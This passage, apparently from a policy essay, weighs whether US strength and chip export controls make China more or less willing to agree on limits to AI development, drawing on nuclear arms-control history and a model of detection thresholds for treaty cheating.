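People who want the United States to race harder often say that American strength will make China willing to negotiate. Anthropic argues that the political systems that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it, which is a reason to want democracies to lead before the rules are written. Critics think the race itself destroys the chance of agreement. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that treating AI as a contest with one winner raises the risk of conflict between the two countries, possibly over Taiwan. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

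According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, Americans who talk loudly about winning against a determined rival could provoke China into becoming one.

Nuclear history gives some support to both sides. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. In 1983 NATO began to deploy new missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks. It later returned, and in 1987 it agreed with the United States to destroy that whole class of missile. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted a deal, so NATO's deployment was not the only reason for the agreement.

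In the model, strength helps if it makes a rival's cheating less likely to succeed. The table's figures are based on the assumption that a cheat who escapes detection always wins, but a country with very few chips might cheat undetected and still lose. If a laggard's secret project would succeed only 30% of the time, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating in the more dangerous case at full enmity falls from 94% to 75%. If the project would succeed 15% of the time or less, the laggard has no reason to cheat. Export controls could therefore make an agreement easier to keep.

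Export controls do not, however, give China a reason to want a speed limit on AI development. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Xi went ahead with the meeting, but China made no major concessions. A government that wanted China to accept a speed limit would probably have to offer something valuable in return, and China's developers lack access to chips more than anything else. Amodei proposes keeping the export controls while seeking cooperation, which leaves American negotiators with less to offer.
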